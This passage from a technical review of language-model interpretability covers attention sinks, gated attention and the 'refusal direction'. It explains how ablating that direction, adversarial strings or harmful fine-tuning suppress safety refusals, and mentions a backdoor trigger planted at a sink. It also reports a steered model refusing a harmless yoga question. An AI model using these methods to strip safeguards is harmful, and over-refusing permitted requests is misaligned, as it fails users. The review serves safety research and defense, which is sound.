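The theorems cover models made only of attention, without feed-forward blocks, normalization or residual connections. The proof also extends to other kinds of attention if the weights always add up to at least some positive constant and adding a token never raises another token's weight. It shows that a sink can be necessary for a head that has to switch on and off, but not that a full language model needs sinks to predict text well.

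### How an extreme value becomes a sink

Sun and colleagues traced how sinks arise in Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, the process starts in the fourth of the model's 64 blocks, which is the feed-forward block of the second layer. For the tokens that become sinks, the SiLU function in this block leaves its input almost unchanged, so the block multiplies two linear functions of the same vector. In a few output channels, the result is approximately

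output_k ≈ λ_k (s · x)²

where x is the normalized input, s is a direction of length one that these channels nearly share, and λ_k is a very large number. Because of the square, a token whose vector has a cosine of 0.9 with s gets about 2,000 times the output of a token with a cosine of 0.02. The shared direction also explains why the same channels always spike together and in nearly fixed proportions.

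The first token reliably lines up with s because it can attend only to itself. Its attention weights are always one, so each attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. Sun and colleagues put every token in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary in first position, and 99.65% produced massive activations. Most of the exceptions across the models were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed during training, as with many glitch tokens. Periods and line breaks can produce massive activations later in the text because they attend mostly to themselves in many early heads.

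The residual stream then carries the extreme values through the middle of the network, because the blocks there add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the end, another feed-forward block (block 62 in Llama 2 7B) cancels them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

In between, normalization makes these tokens nearly identical. For example, if two tokens have the four-channel values (1000, 500, 2, −1) and (1000, 500, −3, 4), RMSNorm turns them into about (1.79, 0.89, 0.004, −0.002) and (1.79, 0.89, −0.005, 0.007). Each head therefore receives nearly the same vector from a spiking token, whatever the text, and computes nearly the same key from it each time. In some heads, most queries match this key better than they match the keys of ordinary tokens, so the spiking token becomes the sink for those heads.

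The evidence for the early steps is strong because Sun and colleagues found the amplifying weights and measured how similar the tokens became. For the last step, they mainly offer two-dimensional plots of queries and keys from example heads. Their training experiments add some support, since a head needs enough dimensions to keep the sink's key apart from the others. With heads of 8 dimensions instead of 128, the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 4.1%, although the model also became worse at predicting text.

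### Removing one without the other

To test which parts of this process are necessary, Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters and changed one part of the design or training at a time. They report training on 100 billion tokens, but their appendix lists 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, which is 10 billion, so one of these figures is wrong. Perplexity in the table measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, and lower is better.

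| Design or training | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Peak activation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Per-channel gate on attention | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Per-head gate on attention | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
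| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Extra normalization limits what each block can add to the residual stream, so the peak activation falls by 86%, while sinks remain about as common. DynamicTanh squeezes each channel separately and can't turn a large spike into a near-constant vector, yet it produced more sinks than the standard design. The model still used the first token as a sink but marked it in another way. Massive activations are therefore how standard pre-norm models make sinks, but other designs can make sinks without them.

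The last row suggests that massive activations can also occur without many sinks. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads focus on nearby text, which matters less if the training loss covers only predictions late in a long text. But they measured the sink ratio on 64-token texts, and this model's training loss never covered such early positions, so the drop from 46.0% to 13.0% may partly reflect how the model behaves at positions where it wasn't trained to make predictions.

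The training recipe affects attention sinks even when the architecture stays the same. Different learning rates gave sink ratios between 18.6% and 51.5%, and doubling the training data raised the ratio to 63.3% and halved the peak. Sun and colleagues treat the sink ratio as a sign of healthy training, which can hold only within one architecture because the gated models had almost no sinks and predicted text just as well.

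Developers have a practical reason to remove massive activations. They often run models with low-precision numbers to save memory and time. If 256 evenly spaced levels must cover the range from −3,818 to 3,818, neighboring levels are about 30 apart, and an ordinary activation of 1 or 2 is rounded to zero. Special techniques reduce this rounding error, but a model without massive activations is easier to compress.

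### Gates and other ways to switch a head off

A gate lets a head switch off without a sink. Qiu and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba's Qwen team, multiply the output of each head by numbers between 0 and 1:

o′ = o ⊙ σ(W x)

Here o is the head's output at the current position, x is the normalized residual stream at that position, W is a learned matrix and σ is the sigmoid function. The softmax weights still add to one, but the head adds nothing to the stream when the gate is closed. Ran-Milo's theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes the output depends only on the weighted average.

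Qiu and colleagues compared several gates in mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, which they trained on 400 billion tokens. Peak activation here is an average over the layers.

| Gate | First-token attention | Peak activation | Perplexity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| On the output, one per channel | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| On the output, one per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
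| On the output, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| On the values | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| On the output, the same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| On the output, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

The last row is the best evidence that sinks serve as an off switch. The gate in that row is like the one in the second row but can't close, and the model kept almost all of its sinks. A gate on the values was also less effective at removing sinks. It depends on the token that a head attends to, so it can't switch the head off for one position and leave it on for another. But it removed most of the massive activations, which again shows that sinks don't require them.

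The per-head gate added only 1.6 million parameters, so model size alone doesn't explain the improvement in perplexity. Gating also made training more stable. In one comparison with a high learning rate, training failed without the gate and succeeded with it. These results agree well with those of Sun and colleagues, who trained a different architecture on different data.

Changing the softmax itself can have a similar effect. One proposal adds 1 to the denominator:

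A_ij = exp(s_ij) / (1 + Σ_m exp(s_im))

If all five tokens in the earlier example have a score of −5, their weights now add up to only 3%. Ordinary softmax would give each of them 20%, for a total of 100%. The extra 1 acts like an invisible token with a score and value of zero. Other proposals replace softmax with separate sigmoid functions or give each head a learned sink that isn't part of the text. In their survey, Su and colleagues count such changes and gates among the main ways to reduce sinks.

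### Gates in long contexts

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether gating helps with long texts. They continued training a standard model and a gated one on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, then used a method called YaRN to extend both to 128,000 tokens without further training. Before the extension, the standard model scored 79.5 at 32,000 tokens on RULER, a benchmark of long-text tasks, and the gated model scored 79.8, so sinks did little harm at lengths the models had trained on. After the extension, the standard model scored 37.9 at 32,000 tokens and 31.7 at 128,000, while the gated model scored 72.9 and 58.8. Qiu and colleagues suggest that sinks adapt poorly when YaRN changes how the model encodes positions, but they didn't test this explanation.

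It is unclear whether the benefit extends to a million tokens. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, point out that Qiu and colleagues tested only up to 128,000 tokens. Kimi K3 has gated attention and a million-token context, but there are only benchmark scores for it, and no published measurements of its sinks at that length. In 69 of its 93 layers, a recurrent state replaces softmax attention, so the usual measure of a sink applies only to the other 24.

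Rizwan and colleagues trained four models of about a million parameters each and found that gating did not have its published effect. This is weak evidence about models thousands of times larger. The researchers also found that sinks, massive activations and a preference for certain positions in the text changed independently, so a model without sinks could still overlook facts in parts of a long document.

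Attention sinks depend on both the training objective and the architecture. A different objective removed almost all sinks from an otherwise unchanged model, and gates removed sinks in the larger models tested while the objective stayed the same. The first result therefore doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that only the objective produces sinks.

### Sinks that move in diffusion models

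Diffusion language models also have sinks, although most of these models lack the causal mask that makes the first token a convenient sink. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025) studied three models that gradually fill in a blanked-out response. They found sinks at the beginning, middle and end of the text, and many moved or vanished between steps.

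Where sinks formed and how they moved varied by model. In LLaDA-8B, which was trained from scratch, sinks formed mostly on punctuation, white space and end-of-text markers, and tended to shift to the right. In Dream-7B, which started from the weights of an ordinary left-to-right model, sinks often began at the rightmost blank and moved left as the model filled in the text. In MMaDA-8B, a model for text and images, most sinks stayed in place.

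Rulli and colleagues then blocked attention to the strongest sinks. At each step, they identified the sinks in every head using the previous step's attention. The table shows the share of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | No sinks blocked | 1 blocked | 5 blocked | 10 blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dream-7B | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| LLaDA-8B | 76% | 75% | 73% | 55% |
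| MMaDA-8B | 54% | 53% | 54% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

Blocking one sink lowered the diffusion models' scores by one to three points, slightly more than the "smaller than 1%" that Rulli and colleagues state in their text. Blocking ten caused large drops in two of the three models. Llama, which generates text from left to right, failed almost completely when one sink was blocked.

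Rulli and colleagues suggest that diffusion models cope better with a missing sink because they fill in only the tokens they are most confident about, and can postpone any that the missing sink makes uncertain. The method may also explain part of the difference, because when sinks move, a head may no longer be using the sink from the previous step, so blocking it removes less. Even if the experiment blocks the right token, a head with access to the whole text may have other suitable tokens to attend to. The claim that the first token is the sink therefore fails in these models, but the broader claim that heads put spare attention on uninformative tokens holds after re-estimation.

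### What happens to safety methods that use sinks

Sinks and massive activations make attention maps and sparse autoencoders, two tools that safety researchers use, less reliable. A map of attention weights can make the first token look important when the head is adding almost nothing to the residual stream. In a gated model, a head can also attend strongly to a token and then have its output blocked by the gate, so researchers would have to record the gates along with the weights. Massive activations can distort the training of a sparse autoencoder because it minimizes squared error. An error of 1% on a peak of 3,818 adds about 1,460 to the loss, so a few tokens with massive activations can outweigh many ordinary ones unless researchers exclude or rescale them.

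Some methods use sinks directly. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, propose a defense for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. If the data contains harmful examples, fine-tuning can undo the model's safety training. Surgery first finds the token that receives the most attention in total, then computes each head's sink value α_h, which is the average attention that the other tokens give to it. The sink divergence of head h is

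d_h = α_h(harmful answers) − α_h(refusals)

where both sets of replies respond to harmful requests. A positive value means that the head attends more to the sink when the reply is harmful. During fine-tuning, Surgery adds a penalty to the ordinary loss f:

f + λ (1/H) Σ_h max(0, d_h)

H is the number of heads and λ is usually 300. A head with a sink value of 0.6 on harmful answers and 0.5 on refusals contributes 0.1 to the sum, which training pushes toward zero. If the two values were reversed, the head would contribute nothing.

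Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 1,000 examples, of which 10% were harmful and the rest were mathematics problems. In the table, "Harmful" is the percentage of answers to new harmful requests that were unsafe, and "best other" is the lowest score among six competing defenses.

| Model | Harmful, no defense | Harmful, best other | Harmful, Surgery | Accuracy, no defense | Accuracy, Surgery |
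|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.6 | 14.8 | 8.9 | 64.7 | 68.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.3 | 9.5 | 8.2 | 77.0 | 77.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27.3 | 17.2 | 11.3 | 90.7 | 89.7 |

The defense worked in this setting and generalized to two other sets of harmful requests. But it was sensitive to hyperparameters. With a learning rate ten times higher, Llama's harmful score rose to 23.3 and its accuracy on the mathematics problems fell to 6.2%.

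The evidence that sinks are the reason for its success is much weaker. In a model protected by another defense, the number of heads with positive divergence rose from 553 to 580 as the share of harmful training data rose from zero to one half, a change of less than 3% of Llama 3 8B's 1,024 heads. Liu and colleagues also switched off heads of each kind, which would be a more direct test, but their description contradicts itself. They write in a heading and a caption that switching off the positive heads makes the model less harmful, but write the opposite in the text below.

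Surgery also lowered the harmful score from 15.1 to 5.5 when the customer's data contained no harmful examples. The penalty requires the model to process harmful answers and refusals throughout fine-tuning, so part of the benefit may come from this extra safety data rather than from the sinks. A useful control would apply the same penalty to some other measurement of the heads.

All three models have ungated softmax attention. Surgery could probably run unchanged in a model with extra normalization or DynamicTanh, since sinks remain common in those models. In a diffusion model, Surgery would have to find the sink again at each step. The sink value is undefined in Mamba, and in a hybrid it is defined only for the softmax layers.

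A gated model is the most difficult case because the code would still run. Some token always receives the most attention, so Surgery would find a "sink" even if that token's share were only 5%. The differences between harmful answers and refusals would usually be small, and training could reduce the penalty to zero without changing much of what the heads contribute. The gates' behavior could also change without affecting the penalty. A developer who checked only that the penalty had fallen would have little reason to suspect a problem.

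If a sink means that a head is off, the closest substitute in a gated model is a closed gate. Surgery could replace the sink value with

α_h = 1 − g_h

where g_h is the average gate value of head h, and leave the rest of the method unchanged. Nobody appears to have tested this. If switching heads off is what matters, the new version should protect a gated model better than the original. If the extra safety data does most of the work, the two should perform about equally well.

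Sinks can also help attackers. Shang and colleagues (2025, cited by Liu and colleagues) planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior set off by a particular trigger, by placing the trigger where a sink forms. Such a trigger would probably have less influence in a model without sinks, but this too would need testing, since an attacker could adapt the method to the gates.

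## The refusal direction and the training that produces it

Surgery tries to protect a model's refusals by controlling its attention heads. Most research on the internals of refusal looks at the residual stream instead. In many chat models, researchers can switch refusals on and off with one vector there, called the refusal direction. Researchers have since disputed the name's implication that a model has a single mechanism for refusing.

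### Definition and causal tests

To compute the direction, researchers run a chat model on harmful and harmless requests and record the residual stream h at one layer and one position. They average each group and subtract:

r = mean(h on harmful requests) − mean(h on harmless requests)

The position is usually one of the template tokens between the user's text and the reply, where the activations can reflect the whole request.

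The average activations of any two sets of texts differ somewhat, so r could reflect only topic or style. Researchers therefore test its effect on refusals by steering and ablation. Steering replaces h with h + r. If the model then refuses harmless requests, the direction is sufficient to cause refusals. Ablation removes the component of h along r, leaving h − (h · r̂) r̂, where r̂ = r / ‖r‖. If the model then stops refusing harmful requests, refusals depend on the direction.

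Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, with an average of (4, 6) on harmful requests and (1, 2) on harmless ones. Then r is (3, 4), its length is 5, and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). A harmful request with the activation (5, 5) has a component of 7 along r̂, and a harmless request with the activation (2, 1) has a component of 2. Adding r to the harmless activation gives (5, 5), so later layers receive the same input as they would for the harmful request. Projecting r̂ out turns both activations into (0.8, −0.6), so later layers receive the same input for both requests. In a real model, the two activations would still differ in thousands of other dimensions.

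Subtracting r also makes the harmful request look harmless, since (5, 5) becomes (2, 1). But it moves the harmless request to (−1, −3), where its component along r̂ is −3, far from the harmless average of 2.2. Subtraction should therefore disturb ordinary replies more than projection does.

### The original result

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran these tests on 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used 128 requests of each kind to compute a candidate vector at every layer and template position, then kept the one that did best in the causal tests without changing replies to harmless requests much. They excluded candidates from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might encode only the opening word of a refusal, such as "I".

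In Llama 3 8B, projecting the direction out lowered the share of replies with a typical refusal phrase from 95% to 1%. The share that a safety classifier judged safe fell from 97% to 15%. Adding the direction increased refusals of harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Projection had little effect on most other abilities. Llama 3 70B's score on MMLU went from 79.9% to 79.8%. But all 13 models scored lower on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Subtraction did more damage than projection, as the two-dimensional example suggests. On Llama 3 8B's own replies to harmless requests, the loss rose from 0.195 to 0.213 with projection and to 0.441 with subtraction.

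The evidence that refusals depend on this one direction is weaker for Llama 2. With the direction projected out, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests without a system prompt, but to only 22.6% with its default one, which contains safety guidelines. Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to about three quarters of the requests whether it had no system prompt, its own, or Llama 2's. Llama 2 therefore seems to have another way of producing safe answers, which the system prompt activates.

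Arditi and colleagues also caution that they don't know what the direction represents. It could be refusal, harm, danger or something with no simple description.

### Harmfulness and refusal are different

The two groups of requests differ both in whether they are harmful and in whether the model refuses them. To separate these properties, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked at harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. They studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at two positions, the last token of the user's request and the last template token before the reply.

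At the end of the user's request, activations for harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the average for refused harmful requests than to the average for answered harmless ones. At the last template token, they were closer to the average for answered harmless requests. The activations therefore seem to reflect mainly harmfulness at the first position and mainly refusal at the second. Leaving out the template tokens lowered Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%, which also suggests that much of the refusal signal forms at those tokens.

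Zhao and colleagues then computed a direction at each position. To test both, they gave the models a harmless request, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, and added a question asking whether it could cause harm. The models normally answered no. Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to yes, which is good evidence that this direction affects how the model assesses harm. Steering along the refusal direction left the answer at no. This is weaker evidence about the refusal direction, because "no" is both the correct answer and a typical way to start a refusal.

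This distinction may resolve a conflict between two earlier results. Arditi and colleagues found that appending a string of odd characters to harmful requests strongly suppressed the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B. Zou and colleagues had reported in 2023 that such strings barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both results can be true if the string blocks the refusal but leaves the representation of harmfulness in place. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern for some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

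### Cones of refusal directions

A difference in averages yields only one vector per layer and position, so it can't reveal whether other directions would also work. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search for directions that pass both causal tests and leave replies to harmless requests unchanged. They then extended the search to whole regions of the form

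λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ_i ≥ 0

where the vectors b_i are perpendicular to each other and have length one. Such a region is a cone. In two dimensions it is the quarter of the plane between b₁ and b₂. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As the number of dimensions rose, more of the directions they sampled from the cones worked poorly, especially in small models.

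A cone with few dimensions is weak evidence of several refusal mechanisms. Suppose refusals depended on a single direction r̂, and b₁ and b₂ lay 45 degrees to either side of it. Adding either one would push the activation partly along r̂, and projecting either one out would remove half of the component along r̂. If losing half is enough to stop refusals, both directions would pass the tests even though only one mechanism exists. This explanation becomes less plausible with more dimensions. If five perpendicular vectors lie at equal angles around r̂, projecting out any one of them removes only a fifth of the component along r̂.

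Perpendicular directions can also affect each other. Projecting one out leaves the other unchanged at that moment, but the nonlinear layers that follow can mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found that projecting out one of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers. They therefore propose a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions u and v meet it if, at every layer in question,

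cos(h, u) = cos(h without v, u) and cos(h, v) = cos(h without u, v)

where "h without v" is the activation in a run with v projected out at every layer.

By penalizing violations of this condition, they found several directions that controlled refusals and barely affected each other. Each was weaker than the ones before it. But in Gemma 2 2B, projecting out four or more together suppressed refusals more than projecting out the standard direction did, whereas combining standard directions from different layers brought no improvement. This is the study's best evidence that more than one mechanism controls refusals.

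It is less clear that a model uses all these directions on ordinary requests. Wollschläger and colleagues optimized strings to suppress one of the independent directions. The strings did suppress it, and 36% of the attacks succeeded. Some inputs can therefore affect the direction, but strings built for that purpose are weak evidence about normal text. The researchers also note that they optimized all the directions toward the same target replies, so their search may have missed other mechanisms.

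### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that aren't dangerous, because they lack information, can't do what the user wants, or avoid giving professional advice. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were almost perpendicular. Directions for safety and content policy were more similar to each other than to those for incomplete or impossible requests.

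Yet steering along any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. Stronger steering made the models refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones at similar rates. The choice of direction mainly changed how the models refused, such as whether they cited a policy or asked for missing information.

Projecting directions out revealed differences that steering had not. With the safety direction removed, the models almost never refused on safety grounds, but they still refused 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal suppressed refusals much more broadly. Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues also found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal and other features specific to certain kinds.

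Some of the similarity between the directions may come from the method. Ten of the 11 comparisons drew their harmless requests from the same pool, so anything unusual about that pool affected those ten directions in the same way.

### How one and many can both be true

A common component can explain why the directions are interchangeable for steering but not for projection. Suppose each kind of refusal k has the direction

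d_k = 0.71 c + 0.71 s_k

where c is common to all kinds, s_k is specific to one, and all these vectors are perpendicular and have length one. Any two of the directions then have a cosine similarity of about 0.5. Adding any of them with strength 10 moves the activation by about 7.1 along c. If c determines whether the model refuses, they will all produce similar refusal rates, while the specific parts can affect the wording.

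Now suppose the activation for a dangerous request is d₁ and the activation for an incomplete question is d₂. Projecting out d₁ removes the first activation completely but turns the second into

d₂ − 0.5 d₁ = 0.35 c + 0.71 s₂ − 0.35 s₁

Half of the common component remains, along with everything specific to incomplete questions, so some refusals could continue, as they did in the experiment. This picture is simplified and was not fitted to the data.

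Different directions can also have the same effect because they all change the first word of the reply. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) studied questions that a model can't answer, where it may either say so or invent an answer. He obtained refusal directions in Qwen3-1.7B from a linear probe, a sparse autoencoder and direct optimization. The three directions were 50 to 81 degrees apart, but each made the model begin most of its replies to these questions with a typical refusal opening, often starting with "As". Only about a third of these replies continued as real refusals. Forcing the same opening without changing any activations gave the same result, so the directions seem to affect how a reply starts more than what the model knows.

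One direction can therefore be enough to control refusals even if other directions also represent them. The 2024 experiments are good evidence that one direction is enough for direct requests to the models they tested, but they don't establish that a model has a single refusal mechanism.

### Refusals depend on the model's persona

Refusals can also disappear when researchers change a direction other than the refusal direction. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) computed a direction for a compliant persona by comparing activations under instructions to be compliant with those under opposite instructions. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama 3.1 8B and −0.28 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so the two were close to perpendicular. Zhong and Li added the persona direction at layer 20, then projected it out at different layers, and measured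 refusals on 313 harmful requests.

| Intervention | Llama refused | Qwen refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Added, then projected out at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Added, then projected out at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Added, then projected out at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Added, random direction projected out at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

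Zhong and Li treat the recovery of refusals at layer 20 in Llama as their strongest evidence that persona controls whether a refusal is expressed. But they added the persona direction at that same layer, so projecting it out there mostly undoes the change before any other layer can process it. The result at layer 22 is more informative because most refusals returned even though two layers had already processed the altered activations. The persona direction must therefore have much of its effect later in the network. Projecting out a random direction did not restore refusals in this way.

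The table also overstates how compliant Llama became. With the persona direction added, 42.2% of its replies bypassed the refusal and 56.2% were degenerate, a category that includes incoherent text. The experiment still shows that a direction nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction can suppress refusals, so a monitor that tracks only the refusal direction could miss this kind of change.

### What safety training adds to a base model

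Base models don't normally refuse requests, but they already separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues took the refusal directions of four chat models and compared them with activations in both the chat models and the corresponding base models. In both versions, cosine similarity to the direction was high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. Pre-training therefore seems to create the representation, and post-training connects it to refusals. This fits the small first-token gaps that Li and colleagues measured in base models.

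How strongly the refusal direction induces refusal varies between models. Arditi and colleagues added each model's refusal direction while it processed harmless requests, then measured the log-odds that the reply would start like a refusal. At log-odds of zero, a refusal opening is as likely as not. The averages were between 1.1 and 2.0 in the six models given supervised fine-tuning for safety. They were between 2.8 and 7.7 in six of the seven models trained with preference optimization, and 0.13 in the seventh, Llama 3 70B. The training method may explain part of the difference, but the two groups also differed in model family, data and tokenizer.

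The location of the signal also varies between models. The best direction came from about a quarter of the way through Llama 2 70B and more than three quarters of the way through Qwen 72B. Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal at the last template token emerged in early layers in Llama 3 8B but only in later layers in Llama 2 7B. Those two models both have 32 layers and similar designs, so the difference may come from their training or tokenizers.

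Kazei describes another possible effect of post-training. Meta's training of Llama 3 included a stage that taught the model to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and incorrectly, and he found no equivalent in the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma. In his tests, Llama 3.2 3B had the most general internal signal of whether an answer would be correct. A probe trained on one set of questions kept 81% of its advantage over simple guessing on other sets, while the probes for the other two models transferred poorly. With only three models, the evidence is suggestive at best.

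### Fine-tuning that moves or preserves the directions

The harmful fine-tuning that Surgery defends against also changes the refusal geometry. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on ten harmful examples and tracked its refusal cone. To compare the original cone with one re-estimated after training, they measured

drift = 1 − (1/k) Σ cos θ_i

where k is the number of dimensions and the θ_i are the angles between the subspaces that contain the two cones. For a single direction that rotates by 60 degrees, the drift is 0.5. During training, the drift increased, harmful requests activated the original cone less strongly, and the model gave more harmful answers.

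Their defense freezes the original weights and trains small edits to the activations. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

L = L_task + λ · average of ‖P(h′ − h)‖²

Here h′ is the edited activation, and P keeps only the part of the edit that lies in the original refusal subspace. With the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example, an edit of (1, 1) has a component of 1.4 along that direction and a squared penalty of 1.96. An edit of (0.8, −0.6) is perpendicular to the direction, so its penalty is zero. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri report that models trained this way resisted harmful requests about as well as the original models and remained competitive on the new tasks.

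These results support the idea that changes in the refusal geometry contribute to the loss of safety. But an edit that the penalty allows could still suppress refusals. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that perpendicular directions can interact in later layers. The compliant persona, for example, is a nearly perpendicular direction that suppresses refusals.

The harmfulness signal seems to survive such training better. Zhao and colleagues report that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely changed it. They also used the signal to build a detector of harmful requests that performed about as well as, or better than, Llama Guard 3. Fine-tuning may therefore break the connection between the signal and refusal while leaving the signal largely intact.

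### Training for redundancy or for reasoning

Developers can train a model to refuse without depending on one direction, for example by projecting the known direction out at random during safety training while still requiring the model to refuse, so that it has to learn another way to do so. Llama 2's behavior with its default system prompt suggests that a standard transformer can have such a second way. But a model that keeps refusing after the old direction is removed may only have come to depend on a different one. A fair test would re-estimate the direction after training and search for several independent ones.

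Developers such as OpenAI train some models to consider written safety rules in their reasoning before they answer. Researchers usually measure the refusal direction at the last template token, before this reasoning starts, so the direction can't include anything the model works out later. They would need to measure it again where the reasoning ends and the answer begins. None of the studies above tested this. Kazei's Qwen3 model can reason before answering, but he switched the reasoning off.

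The harmfulness signal at the end of the user's request comes even earlier, but it may remain useful because it concerns the request, not the reply. It would still miss requests that seem harmless until the model works out what they involve.

Training models to give safe completions instead of refusals would change what the direction represents. Researchers could still compute a direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. But adding it to the model's activations might make the model cautious or vague instead of making it refuse, and a test that searches for refusal phrases would not detect this effect.

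### Claims that depend on the recipe

The vector's values and its best layer depend most directly on the training recipe, so researchers should re-estimate both after any substantial fine-tuning, even if the architecture and tokenizer stay the same.

Adding the refusal direction causes refusals only if post-training taught the model to refuse. It should still do so in most chat models with conventional refusals once the direction is re-estimated, but it may not in a model trained for safe completions. The claim that projecting the direction out removes refusals is more fragile, because a second mechanism that produces refusals can be enough to make it false. The number of directions probably also depends on the training, because teaching a model to decline only dangerous requests does not encourage separate features for declining incomplete ones.

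The separation of harmful from harmless requests depends least on safety training, since it is present in base models and seems to survive fine-tuning that removes refusals. It could still change with the pre-training data. To test the effect of safety training, researchers could give copies of one base model different kinds, such as conventional refusals, safe completions and reasoning about rules, and repeat both causal tests on each copy.

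## Steering and refusal outside the standard transformer

Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction in transformers, and the later studies that split it into several directions also used transformers. But the definition of the refusal direction doesn't require attention, so researchers can compute it in other architectures and test whether it controls refusals there.

### Early tests on Mamba and RWKV

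Early evidence from Paulo and colleagues in 2024 was mixed. They steered models on multiple-choice questions about seven behaviors, including refusal, sycophancy and survival instinct. They computed each steering vector from the residual stream at the answer letter. Steering changed the probability of a behavior by at most 0.15 in Mamba 2.8b and 0.2 in BTLM-3b, the matched transformer. It had little or no effect on refusal in either model. In a larger pair, steering changed refusal less in RWKV-v5 7b than in the chat version of Llama 2 7B.

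This result is weak evidence against a refusal direction in recurrent models. Paulo and colleagues had fine-tuned RWKV on a general chat dataset, whereas Meta had trained Llama 2 extensively to refuse, so Llama 2 probably had more refusal behavior for steering to change.

The other tools transferred better. The tuned lens predicted better at greater depth, as it does in transformers. To test truth probes, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer wrongly when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and correctly when it contained "Alice". They trained probes on easy "Alice" questions and tested them on hard "Bob" questions. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A difference-in-means probe averaged 0.78 in Mamba and 0.75 in BTLM over 11 tasks, though it was near chance on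 two arithmetic tasks in both models.

### Aligning two models with a rotation

A better test needs models that have learned to refuse. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) took refusal directions from two transformers, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and tried to transfer them to other architectures. Their main targets were Falcon-Mamba 7B (which has only Mamba layers), RWKV-6 7B, and Zamba2 7B (a hybrid with attention at 13 of its 81 layers).

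Copying the vector directly would not work, because the coordinates of different models are unrelated. Before any alignment, the cosine similarity between the directions of two models was about 0.01. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore ran both models on the same prompts and fitted a map from the source activations X_s to the target activations X_t. The flexible version of the map is the matrix W that minimizes

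‖W X_s − X_t‖² + λ‖W‖²

The rigid version is the matrix R that minimizes ‖R X_s − X_t‖ subject to RᵀR = I, which means R can rotate or mirror the space but cannot stretch it.

A flexible map can magnify the target's refusal axis and shrink everything else, so unrelated directions may end up pointing partly along that axis. Random directions mapped this way had cosine similarities of up to 0.515 with the target's own refusal direction. A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so if the directions for "harmful" and "written in French" are 80 degrees apart in one model, they stay 80 degrees apart after the rotation. A rotation that fits many directions well is therefore stronger evidence that both models arrange their features similarly.

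In 4,096 dimensions, a rotation has about 8.4 million adjustable angles and can turn any one direction into any other. Bosco and Srinivasan's further claim that a rotation has no freedom to synthesize a direction is therefore too strong for a single direction. If the prompts include harmful and harmless requests, the difference between the two groups is probably one of the largest patterns in the data, and the best rotation may align that difference across the models even if they have little else in common.

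### Transported probes

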